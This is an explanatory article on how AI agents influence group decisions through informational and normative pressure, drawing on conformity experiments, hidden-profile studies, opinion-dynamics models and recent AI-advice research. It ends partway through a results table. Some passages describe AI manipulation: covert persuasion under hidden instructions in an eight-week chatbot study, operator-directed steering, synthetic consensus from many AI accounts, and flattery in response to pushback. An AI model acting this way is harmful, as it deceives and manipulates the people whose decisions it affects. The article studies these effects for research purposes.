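# How AI agents influence group decisions through information and social pressure

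## Social influence in groups and the roles an AI can take

Social influence is the effect people have on one another's judgments, opinions and behaviour. Much of it happens in groups that make decisions, such as juries, committees and project teams. Some of these groups now include an AI agent, a program that processes information about a situation and acts or speaks in it on its own. AI agents are usually built on large language models, which are systems that learn from text to produce text. A group with both human and AI members is called a mixed group.

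In a hypothetical hiring panel, three people compare two applicants, A and B, in a group chat with an AI agent that has read both files. The finance officer on the panel prefers B. The agent mentions that A's last employer credits her with rescuing a failing budget, a detail in a reference that the finance officer had skipped. The officer confirms this in the reference and votes for A. In a second version of the meeting, there is no reference. The agent writes that A is the stronger applicant, and the other two panel members agree within a minute. The finance officer still thinks B is better but doesn't want to hold everyone up, so he or she types "A is fine with me," and the vote for A is unanimous, as it was in the first meeting.

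The officer changed position for a different reason in each meeting, and Deutsch and Gerard defined both reasons in 1955 in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. The first meeting shows informational influence, "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". The second shows normative influence, "an influence to conform with the positive expectations" of another. Meeting those expectations brings warmth and solidarity, while failing to meet them brings alienation. Either influence can occur alone. For example, a person can repeat a group's opinion without believing it, or learn something from an opponent without wanting to agree with them.

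### Three experiments

Deutsch and Gerard were reinterpreting older studies, the first of which was Sherif's (1935) *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception*. Sherif sat people in a dark room, showed them a point of light and asked how far it moved. The light was fixed, but a fixed point in total darkness seems to move. Nineteen people judged alone, and each settled on a private scale, with median estimates from 0.36 to 9.62 inches. When people who had first judged alone then judged in groups of two or three, their estimates converged. In one pair, the gap between the two medians shrank from 6.81 inches to 0.34 over three group sessions. Other people began in a group, and when Sherif tested them alone on a later day, they mostly kept to the group's figure.

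Sherif's subjects had nothing else to go on, so it was reasonable for them to rely on a neighbour's estimate, but the subjects in Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) could see the right answer for themselves. Groups of seven to nine students said aloud which of three lines matched a standard line, a task on which people judging alone err less than 1 per cent of the time. Only one student in each group was a real subject. The rest were accomplices, who all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds, off by at least three quarters of an inch. The 123 real subjects went along in 36.8 per cent of those rounds. Subjects erred 3.6 per cent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 per cent against two and 31.8 per cent against three, and adding more opponents made little difference. Subjects with one ally who answered correctly erred a quarter as often as those facing a unanimous group.

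Subjects varied widely around the average. In his fuller account, *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) reported that 24 per cent of subjects never gave a wrong answer, while 27 per cent gave eight or more wrong answers out of twelve. Retellings of the study tend to leave out that most answers were correct.

Asch's experiment mixes the two influences. If several people with normal eyesight all disagree with you, that is some evidence that you are wrong, and contradicting them aloud is also embarrassing. Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two influences by testing 101 New York University students with Asch's lines. Each student judged one series with the lines in view and another from memory, with 24 chances in total to copy a wrong answer.

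In the face-to-face version, three accomplices spoke their answers aloud, as in Asch's experiment. In the anonymous version, students sat behind partitions, pressed buttons, and watched lamps that supposedly showed the others' choices. In a third version, which kept the partitions and lamps, students were told that they formed a team and that the five teams out of twenty with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. Some students in the first two versions also wrote down their own answer before seeing anyone else's, either on an unsigned sheet that they later threw away or on a signed sheet they knew the experimenter would collect.

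| Setting in Deutsch and Gerard | Wrote nothing first | Unsigned sheet first | Signed sheet first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 | 1.67 | 2.52 |
| Anonymous | 5.92 | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| Anonymous, with a team prize | 12.47 | not run | not run |

The figures are average numbers of wrong answers in the accomplices' direction. Hiding people from each other lowered conformity, though only by about a sixth among those who wrote nothing first. The experimenters admitted that many students had not grasped how anonymous they were. The team prize doubled conformity. Seven of the fifteen students in the prize condition spontaneously mentioned feeling an obligation to the others, compared with none in the plain anonymous condition, and Deutsch and Gerard attributed the increase to normative influence. This is plausible, but a prize for accuracy might also have led students to think that the others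 were looking more carefully. It seems clear that conforming out of obligation worked against the team's interest, because every copied error counted against the team.

Even the anonymous students made far more errors than people who judge alone. Deutsch and Gerard attributed these extra errors to informational influence, which they compared to the effect of "a measuring or computing machine" that contradicts one's eyes. They wrote that such a machine could change a person's mind, but not through normative influence, "except in the most indirect sense".

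### Compliance and conversion

Informational and normative influence can result in compliance or conversion. Compliance is agreeing in public while keeping one's private view, and conversion is a change of private view that lasts when the group is not watching. According to the textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming*, informational influence normally ends in private acceptance, whereas normative influence comes from wanting a group's acceptance. However, someone who gives in to keep the peace may later come to believe what they said.

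A vote looks the same whether the voter was persuaded or just went along with the group, so experimenters have to vary the conditions to tell which happened. The simplest method is to compare public answers with private ones. When Asch let 14 subjects write their answers down while the majority still spoke aloud, errors fell from 36.8 to 12.5 per cent. An answer that people give only when others can hear it is probably compliance. But privacy is hard to arrange. All but one of these subjects assumed that the experimenter would compare their sheets with the majority's answers, so they may have made some of the remaining errors to save face. Deutsch and Gerard went further by using partitions to keep answers anonymous.

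Testing people again after a delay is a stricter way to check whether they have accepted a group's view. Sherif's subjects who kept using the group's estimate when tested alone in a later session had apparently come to believe it. The experimenter could still hear their answers, though he had no stake in the group's estimate.

The kind of question also helps distinguish information from pressure. Other people's answers are evidence when a question has a checkable answer, but a show of hands is much weaker evidence when the question depends on values, such as whether a panel should prefer loyalty to ambition. A shift that follows a bare count of opinions on a values question therefore looks more like pressure. This is a rough guide at best, because an argument can also inform people about values, and the group's view of its purpose matters too. In the experiment behind *Effectiveness of Informational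 and Normative Influences in Group Decision-Making*, people exchanged notes with four supposed fellow members, but the experimenters had written the notes to carry either informational or normative influence. Normative notes worked better when the instructions stressed group harmony, and informational notes worked better when the instructions stressed getting the decision right.

Informational and normative influence usually occur together in ordinary discussion because, as Deutsch and Gerard pointed out, uncertainty makes people more susceptible to both. People who are unsure of their own judgment rely more on other people's and have less of a position to defend. Students in their experiment copied more errors when judging lines from memory than when the lines were in view (2.60 versus 2.20). Those who started with the memory series also copied more errors overall, perhaps because giving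 in once made it easier to give in again.

People's own explanations are also hard to categorize. Some of the students who yielded told Asch that they had quickly concluded "I am wrong, they are right", while others suspected that the majority had been misled by an optical illusion but followed it anyway. Some students who kept dissenting came to believe the majority was correct, but felt obliged to report what they saw. A person's public answer therefore doesn't reliably show whether they privately agree with the majority.

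A group researcher writing for Social Science Space goes further and calls the whole distinction a product of research without real group communication. The criticism is fair for the experiments above, in which nobody could give a reason for an answer. In a conversation, one remark can both supply a fact and show where the group is heading, so the influences are harder to separate while people are talking. But a private ballot a week later would still reveal the difference between the two finance officers.

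### The hidden profile

Real groups do exchange reasons, and a second line of research examines which ones they discuss. Its main tool is the hidden profile, a group task in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gives an example that applies easily to the hiring panel. Suppose there are seven facts in favour of applicant A and four in favour of B, all equally important. Everyone on the panel has read all four facts favouring B, but the members have only one of the facts favouring A in common.

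| Panel member | Facts for A | Facts for B |
|---|---|---|
| Director | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Finance officer | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Team leader | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| All three together | a1 to a7 | b1 to b4 |

Each member knows four facts that favor B and three that favor A, but the panel as a whole knows seven that favor A and four that favor B. If the members voted without discussion, they would all choose B, even though their combined information favors A. Discussion should correct this, because each member knows two facts favoring A that the others don't, and everyone already knows the facts favoring B.

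Groups usually fail to choose the best option when the information favouring it is split among their members. Stasser and Titus had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student body president, one of whom had twice as many good points as either rival. When every member had read everything, 83 per cent of 18 groups picked that candidate. When each member saw only two of his eight good points, an arrangement called a hidden profile, 18 per cent of 38 groups picked him, even though the instructions had warned that members might hold different information. All seven of those groups included at least two people who favoured him from the start. A meta-analysis of 65 such studies by Lu and colleagues, cited in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, found groups eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the profile was hidden.

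Groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows, a pattern called the shared information bias, partly because a fact known to more people has more chances to be mentioned. If each member of a three-person group mentions any given fact they know with probability p, independently of the others, a fact known to one member comes up with probability p, and a fact known to all three comes up with probability 1 − (1 − p)³. When p is 0.3, these probabilities are 30 per cent and about 66 per cent. The gap widens in larger groups unless people compensate for it. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* adds that shared arguments are also more likely to be repeated once someone has raised them.

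In a hidden profile, social pressure also makes it harder for members to share what they know. Members tend to recall facts that support the option they already like, and Stasser and Titus suggest that people in a debate expect one another to argue for their own side. The researcher at Social Science Space reports that groups in general agreement on one option never said anything good about the others. The team leader who knows a6 therefore has to raise it in a group that seems to have already decided.

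In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked three-person groups to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups focused on facts that all members already knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

### What position the AI occupies

An AI agent can take several roles in a group. The simplest is the disclosed member, which everyone knows is a program and which takes part in the discussion, perhaps with a vote. Deutsch and Gerard's example of a computing machine suggests that such an agent should influence people mainly through information, since few people worry about disappointing a measuring instrument. However, the instrument in their example didn't talk. An agent could also exert social pressure through their "indirect" route. On a hiring panel, for example, once two colleagues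 have sided with the agent, anyone who contradicts it also contradicts them.

An undisclosed AI member is a participant whom the others have not been told is an AI, so they have every reason to respond to it as a colleague whose good opinion matters. Psychologists planted members in groups long before language models existed. For *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes*, Sherif ran seven pairs in which one partner secretly kept to a range of estimates fixed in advance. In Deutsch and Gerard's anonymous rooms, students saw lamps that they thought other students were operating, but an accomplice controlled them all from a set of master switches. The highest conformity in the study came from students who believed their teammates were operating the lamps. People can evidently feel obliged to a signal if they think a person is behind it.

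A facilitator runs the discussion by asking questions, summarising and moving it on, but has no vote. In a hidden profile, this role has considerable influence, because whoever decides what to ask next also affects whether a6 comes up. Whether AI facilitators improve decisions is an empirical question. An agent can also be one of several advisers, alongside human experts or other programs, whom members consult, often separately and before the meeting. If all three panel members privately ask the same model about the applicants, they may arrive with the same point and mistake their agreement for three independent judgments.

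In an online community, one operator can run many AI accounts. Other members may then see synthetic consensus, the false appearance that many independent people agree. Asch's classroom findings about how many human opponents it takes to sway someone may not apply to the number of AI agents.

In any of these positions, an agent's influence may be deliberate or unintended. A recruiter who favours B could instruct the panel's agent to persuade the others. Another agent, asked only for a neutral summary, might put B's strengths first because they appear in every member's notes. Both are examples of steering, which means moving a group's topics, wording or choice in a particular direction, whether or not anyone intends it. A transcript of one meeting may not show whether the steering was deliberate. Finding out requires seeing the agent's instructions or comparing many meetings with and without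 those instructions.

In Sherif's ordinary groups, nobody was trying to persuade anyone, but their estimates still converged. Asch's accomplices were told to state their answers clearly and firmly, but never to argue or act surprised when the subject disagreed. Results from an agent instructed to persuade people therefore don't transfer directly to one that only takes the minutes, though an agent without such instructions can still influence a group.

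## How much weight a group gives to what an AI says

How far an AI agent pulls a group towards what it says depends on its influence weight, the share of a member's new opinion that comes from the agent. Suppose a panel member puts the chance that applicant A will do well at 0.3, hears the agent put it at 0.9, and moves to 0.36. The member has moved a tenth of the way to the agent's estimate, so the agent's weight was 0.1. Whether a weight this small is harmless depends on how long the discussion goes on and how firmly people hold their first opinions.

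### Repeated averaging

The DeGroot model treats a discussion as repeated averaging. In each round, every member replaces their opinion with a weighted average of all the opinions in the group, including their own:

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xⱼ(t) is member j's opinion after t rounds, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that member i gives to member j. The weights each member gives add up to 1. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) traces this rule to the social psychologist French, who wanted to measure social power, meaning how much a person's starting opinion counts in the group's final one. DeGroot later generalised the rule so that experts could merge their probability estimates.

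Suppose three panel members are judging the claim that applicant A will stay for at least two years. They start with beliefs of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, where 0 means certainly false and 1 means certainly true. An AI agent says 0.9 and never changes its estimate. Each person gives the agent a weight of 0.1 and gives 0.3 to each of the three people, themselves included. After one round, everyone's belief is

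0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4) = 0.36

The three people now agree, because they all applied the same weights to the same opinions. Each further round moves them a tenth of the remaining distance to the agent's figure of 0.9. Their mean started 0.6 below that figure, so after t rounds it is 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.9ᵗ. It passes 0.5 in the fourth round, reaches about 0.55 after five rounds and 0.69 after ten, and approaches 0.9 over time.

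In the long run, only the agent's opinion counts, although each person gives it a third of the weight they give a colleague. A smaller weight would delay agreement but wouldn't change the opinion the group settles on. The tutorial calls a participant who never changes their opinion "stubborn", and shows that if a group has exactly one such participant, whose influence reaches everyone directly or through others, all opinions converge on that participant's view.

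However, this result is fragile. If the director also refuses to move from 0.2, the other two members settle at 0.375, because they keep giving 0.2 a weight of 0.3 and 0.9 a weight of 0.1. The result also depends on the agent never changing its view. If it kept a fifth of its own view each round and took the rest from the average of the three people, everybody would converge on about 0.37. Real agents may behave more like this than like the fixed agent. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) fitted such models to 20-round discussions among AI agents and found that their average openness to others was above 80 per cent. An agent fixed at 0.9 better represents one whose operator has told it to hold a position.

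### Holding on to a first view

People don't usually forget why they held their first opinion. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, built this into the averaging process by letting the conditions that produced the first opinion keep acting in every round. *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (2026) gives the usual form of the rule, in which s is a person's openness to influence:

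new opinion = s × (weighted average of current opinions) + (1 − s) × first opinion

With s at 1, this is the DeGroot model again, and with s at 0 the person never moves. If the three panel members give half the weight to their first view, s is 0.5, and the group's mean m settles where

m = 0.5 × (0.09 + 0.9m) + 0.5 × 0.3

which gives about 0.35. The individual members end up at about 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, so half of their original disagreement survives.

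| Rounds | Mean with averaging only | Mean with half the weight on the first view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.35 |

The two columns differ only in anchoring. The agent says the same thing in both, and people divide their attention between it and their colleagues in the same way. Without anchoring, the agent's opinion eventually replaces the group's, but with it, the agent's opinion makes up one eleventh of the final mean however long the meeting lasts. Even slight anchoring has a large effect. If people give their first view only a tenth of the weight, the mean stops at about 0.58. Measuring how far people move after hearing an AI once therefore doesn't show where a long discussion would take them, and it also helps to know whether they formed a view beforehand. Deutsch and Gerard's students copied far fewer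 errors when they had first written down an answer, as though writing had anchored them.

Both models leave out the content of what people say. *Dynamical Networks of Influence in Small Group Discussions* (2018), which uses a similar averaging rule, acknowledges that it assigns weights to people, not arguments. In the models, an agent that repeats "0.9" ten times gets ten chances to move people, although a sensible listener learns little from the tenth repetition. Averaging also can't take a group outside the range of opinions it started with. If everyone in a hidden profile initially favours applicant B, no weighted average of their opinions can produce the correct switch to A. An agent that supplies a missing fact can therefore justifiably change a decision by much more than its weight would suggest.

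The models also give each member a single opinion, so they can't distinguish the finance officer who was persuaded from the one who typed "A is fine with me". The standard versions keep the weights fixed, whereas people's trust in an AI changes with its record. There is also little evidence on how well the models describe people. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) notes that tests in real social settings remain limited because data from people are slow and expensive to collect. One exception is *Modeling Human-AI Team Decision Making* (2022), which tested influence models on human groups that answered a series of questions while judging the expertise of their own members and some imperfect AI agents. The models are most useful for working out what a given set of weights would lead to, but the weights have to come from experiments.

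### Facts, judgement and difficulty

Experimenters usually measure weight by asking for an estimate, showing some advice and asking again. If someone forecasts 100, sees advice of 200 and changes the forecast to 155, the advice had a weight of 0.55. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people gave a weight of 0.65 to an enterprise AI, 0.55 to a personal AI and 0.55 to a human expert. The 95 per cent interval for the human expert ran from 0.37 to 0.71, so the ranking is uncertain, but all three figures are well above the 0.1 in the worked example. A panel member who started at 0.3 and gave the agent's 0.9 a weight of 0.55 would move to 0.63 in one step, slightly further than seven rounds of averaging would take the group. However, the forecasters each worked alone with one piece of advice, and people may weigh an AI's advice differently when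 they also hear from colleagues.

The weight people give to an AI's answer depends on the kind of question. Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini (2022), in *Social influences in the digital era*, compared an AI with a human on a task that had a correct answer and on one that didn't. For the first task, 156 people saw eight pictures of between 138 and 288 white dots, each for seven seconds, too briefly to count them. They estimated the number alone, then saw the pictures again along with one estimate labelled "AI" and another labelled "human being". The researchers had made up both estimates, setting one 15 per cent above the true number and the other 15 per cent below it, and they swapped the labels for half of the participants. On average, people's new answers differed from the AI's estimate by 26 per cent of their own figure and from the human's by 31 per cent, a small difference (0.20 standard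 deviations) in the AI's favour.

In the last stage, people estimated the same pictures again without any advice. Their estimates had risen by 35 dots on average when the AI had given the high estimates, and by 16 when the human had. The AI's advice still affected people's estimates after it was removed, as one would expect if they had treated it as information. But this test took place in the same session, so it doesn't show how long the effect would have lasted. When asked which source was more accurate, 121 of the 156 people chose the AI, although both had been equally wrong.

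The second task had no correct answer. Another 102 people looked at dreamlike pictures from the card game Dixit and rated which of two concepts fitted each one better. One concept was labelled as an AI's suggestion and the other as a human's. On an 11-point scale, ratings averaged 4.74 points from the human's concept and 5.26 from the AI's. A neutral rating would have been 5 points from each, so people leaned towards the human's concept by about a quarter of a point. This preference was statistically reliable but small. Nobody rated the pictures without labels first, so the experiment doesn't show how much either source changed anyone's mind.

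Riva and colleagues attributed the reversal to perceived expertise, since people expected a machine to count well and a human to understand feelings, and warned that this might change as AI improved. Their experiments predate the wide use of chatbots, and later results on subjective questions are less clear. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to evaluate answers to objective and subjective economic questions, and varied what they were told about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. People showed no systematic preference for the human answers. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of consumer research with 76,142 participants, found a small average aversion to AI (0.21 standard deviations) that depended strongly on context and was changing rapidly.

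A separate meta-analysis of 163 studies, summarised by MIT Sloan, suggests that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and when the decision doesn't seem to require attention to an individual's circumstances. A hiring panel might therefore accept an agent's count of each applicant's years of experience but ignore its opinion about who would get on with the team.

An AI can still have some influence on values. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people's opinions moved on normative questions, though less than on informative ones. Riva and colleagues also describe a study by Lucas and colleagues (2019) in which people ranked ten artworks by importance, talked to an artificial agent and could then change their ranking. The agent influenced them when it used informational tactics but not when it used normative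 ones, so giving information can apparently work even on a matter of taste.

People give more weight to others, whether human or machine, when a task is difficult. Asch's subjects conformed more when he made the differences between the lines smaller, and *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that AI models also conform most on the tasks they find hardest. In the studies that Riva and colleagues reviewed, people tended not to follow robots and other artificial agents when the right answer was clear, but became more likely to follow them when the task was ambiguous. Difficulty may also increase reliance on AI more than reliance on people. A paper by Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), cited in *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information*, reports that people rely more on algorithms than on social influence as a task becomes harder. It is reasonable to rely on advice when you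 can't work out the answer, but it means people give an AI the most weight when they are least able to check it.

### Whether the AI gives reasons

Riva's AI gave only a number or phrase, but agents built on language models can explain their answers. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of explanations on moral choices, where people might be expected to resist a machine. Their 165 participants answered 18 dilemmas, most of them about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered without hearing anyone else. A second group answered aloud on a video call with six accomplices, who all gave the same scripted answer. A third group heard an "AI" state its choice, and a fourth heard it also justify that choice in one or two sentences, for example by appealing to minimising harm. The "AI" was a hidden operator playing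 recordings of a synthetic voice. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the scripted answer went against what the researchers expected participants to find acceptable.

On the researchers' index, where a lower score means more conformity, the human majority scored 1.12, the AI with reasons 1.23 and the AI without reasons 1.56. The AI was significantly more influential when it gave reasons (a difference of 0.80 standard deviations). The AI with reasons and the human majority didn't differ significantly, but with about 40 people in each group, this doesn't establish that they were equally influential. According to the paper, the index measures distance from the control group's answers, yet the researchers interpret a small distance as conformity. The control group hadn't heard from anyone, so answers close to theirs would normally suggest independence. The ranking needs to be repeated with a clearer measure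 before anyone relies on it.

Comparing participants' spoken answers with those they then wrote on an individual form is more informative, and doesn't depend on this index. In the human group, 56 per cent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6 per cent for the AI with reasons and 0.8 per cent for the bare AI. People facing six other people often complied aloud but wrote a different answer. They had much less reason to pretend with the AI. One participant who had heard the bare AI asked, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

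The researchers conclude that the AI's reasons truly changed people's moral judgments. The small gap between what people said and what they wrote fits this, but it would also appear if people had ignored the AI, which is how the researchers explain the even smaller gap for the AI that gave no reasons. Participants filled in the forms during the session, so the study can't show whether any change lasted. It compared one AI that gave reasons with six people who gave none, and had no group in which humans gave reasons, so it also can't show whether an argument carries more weight when it comes from an AI. AI may exert some social pressure too, as Venerina and colleagues cite research by Liel and Zalmanson (2025) in which discomfort at disagreeing with an AI accounted for part of people's conformity to it.

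The quality of an AI's reasons also matters. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026) that varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. People seldom adopted the badly justified advice. This is encouraging because it suggests that people judge the explanation itself rather than accepting any advice that comes with one.

Good explanations can still fail to change a decision. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people make a donation decision with real incentives after discussing it with a chatbot or another person, or after receiving no advice. The chatbots shared more facts than the human advisers, and more often gave an opinion and justified their recommendation. Participants also judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing, as well as more sycophantic. Yet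 donations didn't differ across the three conditions. Since human advice made no difference either, these decisions may have been unusually hard to change. Still, the experiment gives reason not to infer influence from ratings of trust. Similarly, the meta-analysis of 163 studies found that the preference for AI was stronger in people's attitudes than in their behaviour.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

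In all of these experiments, the researchers made sure that people heard what the AI said. In ordinary use, the subject may never come up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much this matters. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use it for four weeks before any persuasion on the main topic began. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their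 position.

The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. When the researchers counted support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert effect was only just distinguishable from zero. The open effect was much clearer, but the researchers measured it right after the conversation, so some of it may have faded.

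This is partly because the chatbot rarely got the chance to argue; it mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had come across the topic, so the researchers added an economics news story and some suggested conversation topics to the platform. Even then, 40 per cent never encountered it.

But rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect. Among people whom the covert instructions reached, the estimated effect was still only 0.068. Participants whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for the topic received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few openings, yet they were no more persuaded. This doesn't fit the DeGroot model well, because in that model an agent whose opinion never changes pulls the others closer to its view every time it speaks. Velez and colleagues suggest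 that a passing mention is a weak form of argument. The sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one.

People in the covert group were more likely than those with the unmodified chatbot to say that their chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. These differences were small (0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations), but the chatbot's instructions had been deliberately restrained.

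Participants in this experiment talked to the chatbot alone and didn't have to reach a decision with anyone else, so the low exposure is a poor guide to what happens in a group that has already chosen its topic. A panel deciding between A and B discusses them for the whole meeting, and an agent slanted towards B can argue for it throughout. A smaller test that Velez and colleagues ran during the first four weeks comes closer to this situation. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was secretly told to present social media favourably to some of them and even-handedly to the rest. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Hidden slant seems to matter much more when the conversation is already about the slanted topic.

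None of these figures can be used as an influence weight in the worked example, because the chatbot argued for a side and didn't state a number for people to move towards. The experiment also can't show what happens after one member of a group changes position. That member might repeat the agent's argument to colleagues who would have distrusted it from a machine, or might help form a majority that others don't want to oppose. A group could also be harder to persuade than its members would be individually, because one person who notices the slant can point it out to everyone.

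### From one person to a group

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared how individuals and groups used AI advice to predict whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. Ninety-three people worked alone, and 92 groups of two or three discussed each case in a chat room until they agreed. All of them saw a short profile of the defendant and the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring algorithm that some American states have used. COMPAS is not a conversational agent and gave no reasons for its predictions.

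Individuals gave the same final answer as the algorithm in 60 per cent of cases, and groups did so in 73 per cent. Groups followed it more often than individuals when it was right, but also when it was wrong (68 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent). These effects largely cancelled out, and the groups' accuracy of 57.8 per cent wasn't significantly better than the individuals' 55.3 per cent. Groups whose members differed more in their ways of thinking relied on the algorithm less, though this didn't make them more accurate.

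In the chat logs, members used the prediction as a starting point for their own opinions and as a tiebreaker when they disagreed. This may explain why groups followed the algorithm more often than individuals did, without assuming that people trust an algorithm more in company. Tie-breaking alone could produce roughly the difference that Chiang and colleagues found. Suppose each member independently sides with the algorithm 60 per cent of the time, as the individuals did. A group of three that goes with its majority will then match the algorithm in about 65 per cent of cases. A pair that settles every disagreement in the algorithm's favour will match it in 84 per cent, because it departs from the algorithm only when both members do. The experiment had 49 groups of three and 43 pairs, so the average would be about 74 per cent, close to the observed 73. For cases in which the algorithm was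 wrong, the same calculation gives about 65 per cent, compared with the observed 68.

Real members don't judge independently, and some side with the algorithm more often than others, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, the calculation shows that an AI's advice can decide the outcome more often in a group than for individuals, even if no member gives it more weight.

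## How false or one-sided information from an AI enters a decision

The groups that used COMPAS had no way to look up the right answer. A hiring panel can often check what its AI agent says, but whether checking reveals a problem depends on how the bad information arose. The agent may make a mistake, such as crediting applicant A with rescuing a budget when her predecessor did it. It may report accurately from an incomplete file, so that its recommendation is wrong even though everything it says is true. Or someone may have instructed or trained it to mislead the panel.

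### Honest error

When an AI makes an honest mistake, the false statement is as fluent and specific as the true ones around it. Anyone who has the source can check it. The finance officer who opens the reference, for example, will see that it credits someone else. The mistake goes uncorrected if nobody has the source or nobody thinks to check it.

According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), developers have improved accuracy by grounding answers in relevant documents, but errors remain. Asking the agent to check itself doesn't reliably correct them. Axios describes AI systems that respond to pushback with flattery and other persuasion techniques, and chatbots that admit a mistake and then make another.

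People often accept these errors. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes an experiment in which 359 people followed an AI's advice 92.7 per cent of the time when it was right and 79.8 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Explanations don't necessarily help people tell right advice from wrong. In a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading AI explanations made diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve them (*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*). Students who read misleading explanations were not reliably more confident when they were right, so a colleague couldn't have judged their accuracy from their confidence.

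A group can also correct an error if someone admits to not knowing, because the others then know that the question is still open. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still admit ignorance when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get them wrong.

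In one of the experiments, people without the AI declined to answer 44 per cent of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 3 per cent. The effect was just as strong when the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it. When people weren't rewarded for accuracy, access to the AI reduced correct answers from 27.5 to 9.2 per cent. In the one experiment that measured confidence, access to the AI raised the average from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale. People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out.

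Financial incentives helped a little. When people in the same experiment earned ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, they consulted the AI on 4.9 questions instead of 5.4, and their correct answers rose from 10 to 17 per cent. They still almost never said "I don't know". These results show what people do when an AI is wrong, but don't measure how often it is wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest question but frequently answered the others correctly.

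The participants worked alone, but a simple calculation suggests how the faulty AI could affect a group. Suppose three people prepare separately for a meeting, and each is as likely to be right as the participants were. Without the AI, the chance that at least one of them has the right answer is 62 per cent (1 − 0.725³). If all three have consulted the faulty AI, it is 25 per cent (1 − 0.908³). This assumes that their errors are independent. If the AI gave them all the same wrong answer, the chance that anyone was right would be lower still, and they would seem to confirm one another.

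### True but incomplete information

Suppose the panel's agent has only the director's notes. It counts three facts for applicant A and four for B, and recommends B. That is the right conclusion from those notes, and fact-checking wouldn't reveal a problem because all seven facts are true. Only the finance officer and the team leader can correct the recommendation, by adding the four facts about A that the director doesn't have. But they already preferred B, and the recommendation gives them another reason to stop looking.

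*How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) compared fully and partly informed AI members in a hidden profile task with 215 students in 81 teams. Each team had up to 30 minutes to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate, Gamma, had seven good points and three bad ones, while each rival had four good points and six bad ones. The researchers divided these 40 facts among three information sheets so that most people would at first prefer a rival.

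In 25 teams, three people each memorised one sheet and had no AI. In another 28, three people did the same but could also consult Alex, a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 that had the facts from all three sheets. In the last 28 teams, two people had a sheet each and Alex had the third. The researchers didn't tell the teams how much Alex knew.

| | No AI | Partly informed Alex | Fully informed Alex |
|---|---|---|---|
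| Teams that chose Gamma | 28% | 29% | 68% |
| Unshared facts that members mentioned | 39% | 58% | 79% |
| Teams that followed Alex's advice | – | 41% | 79% |
| Average trust in Alex (1 to 5) | – | 3.21 | 3.47 |

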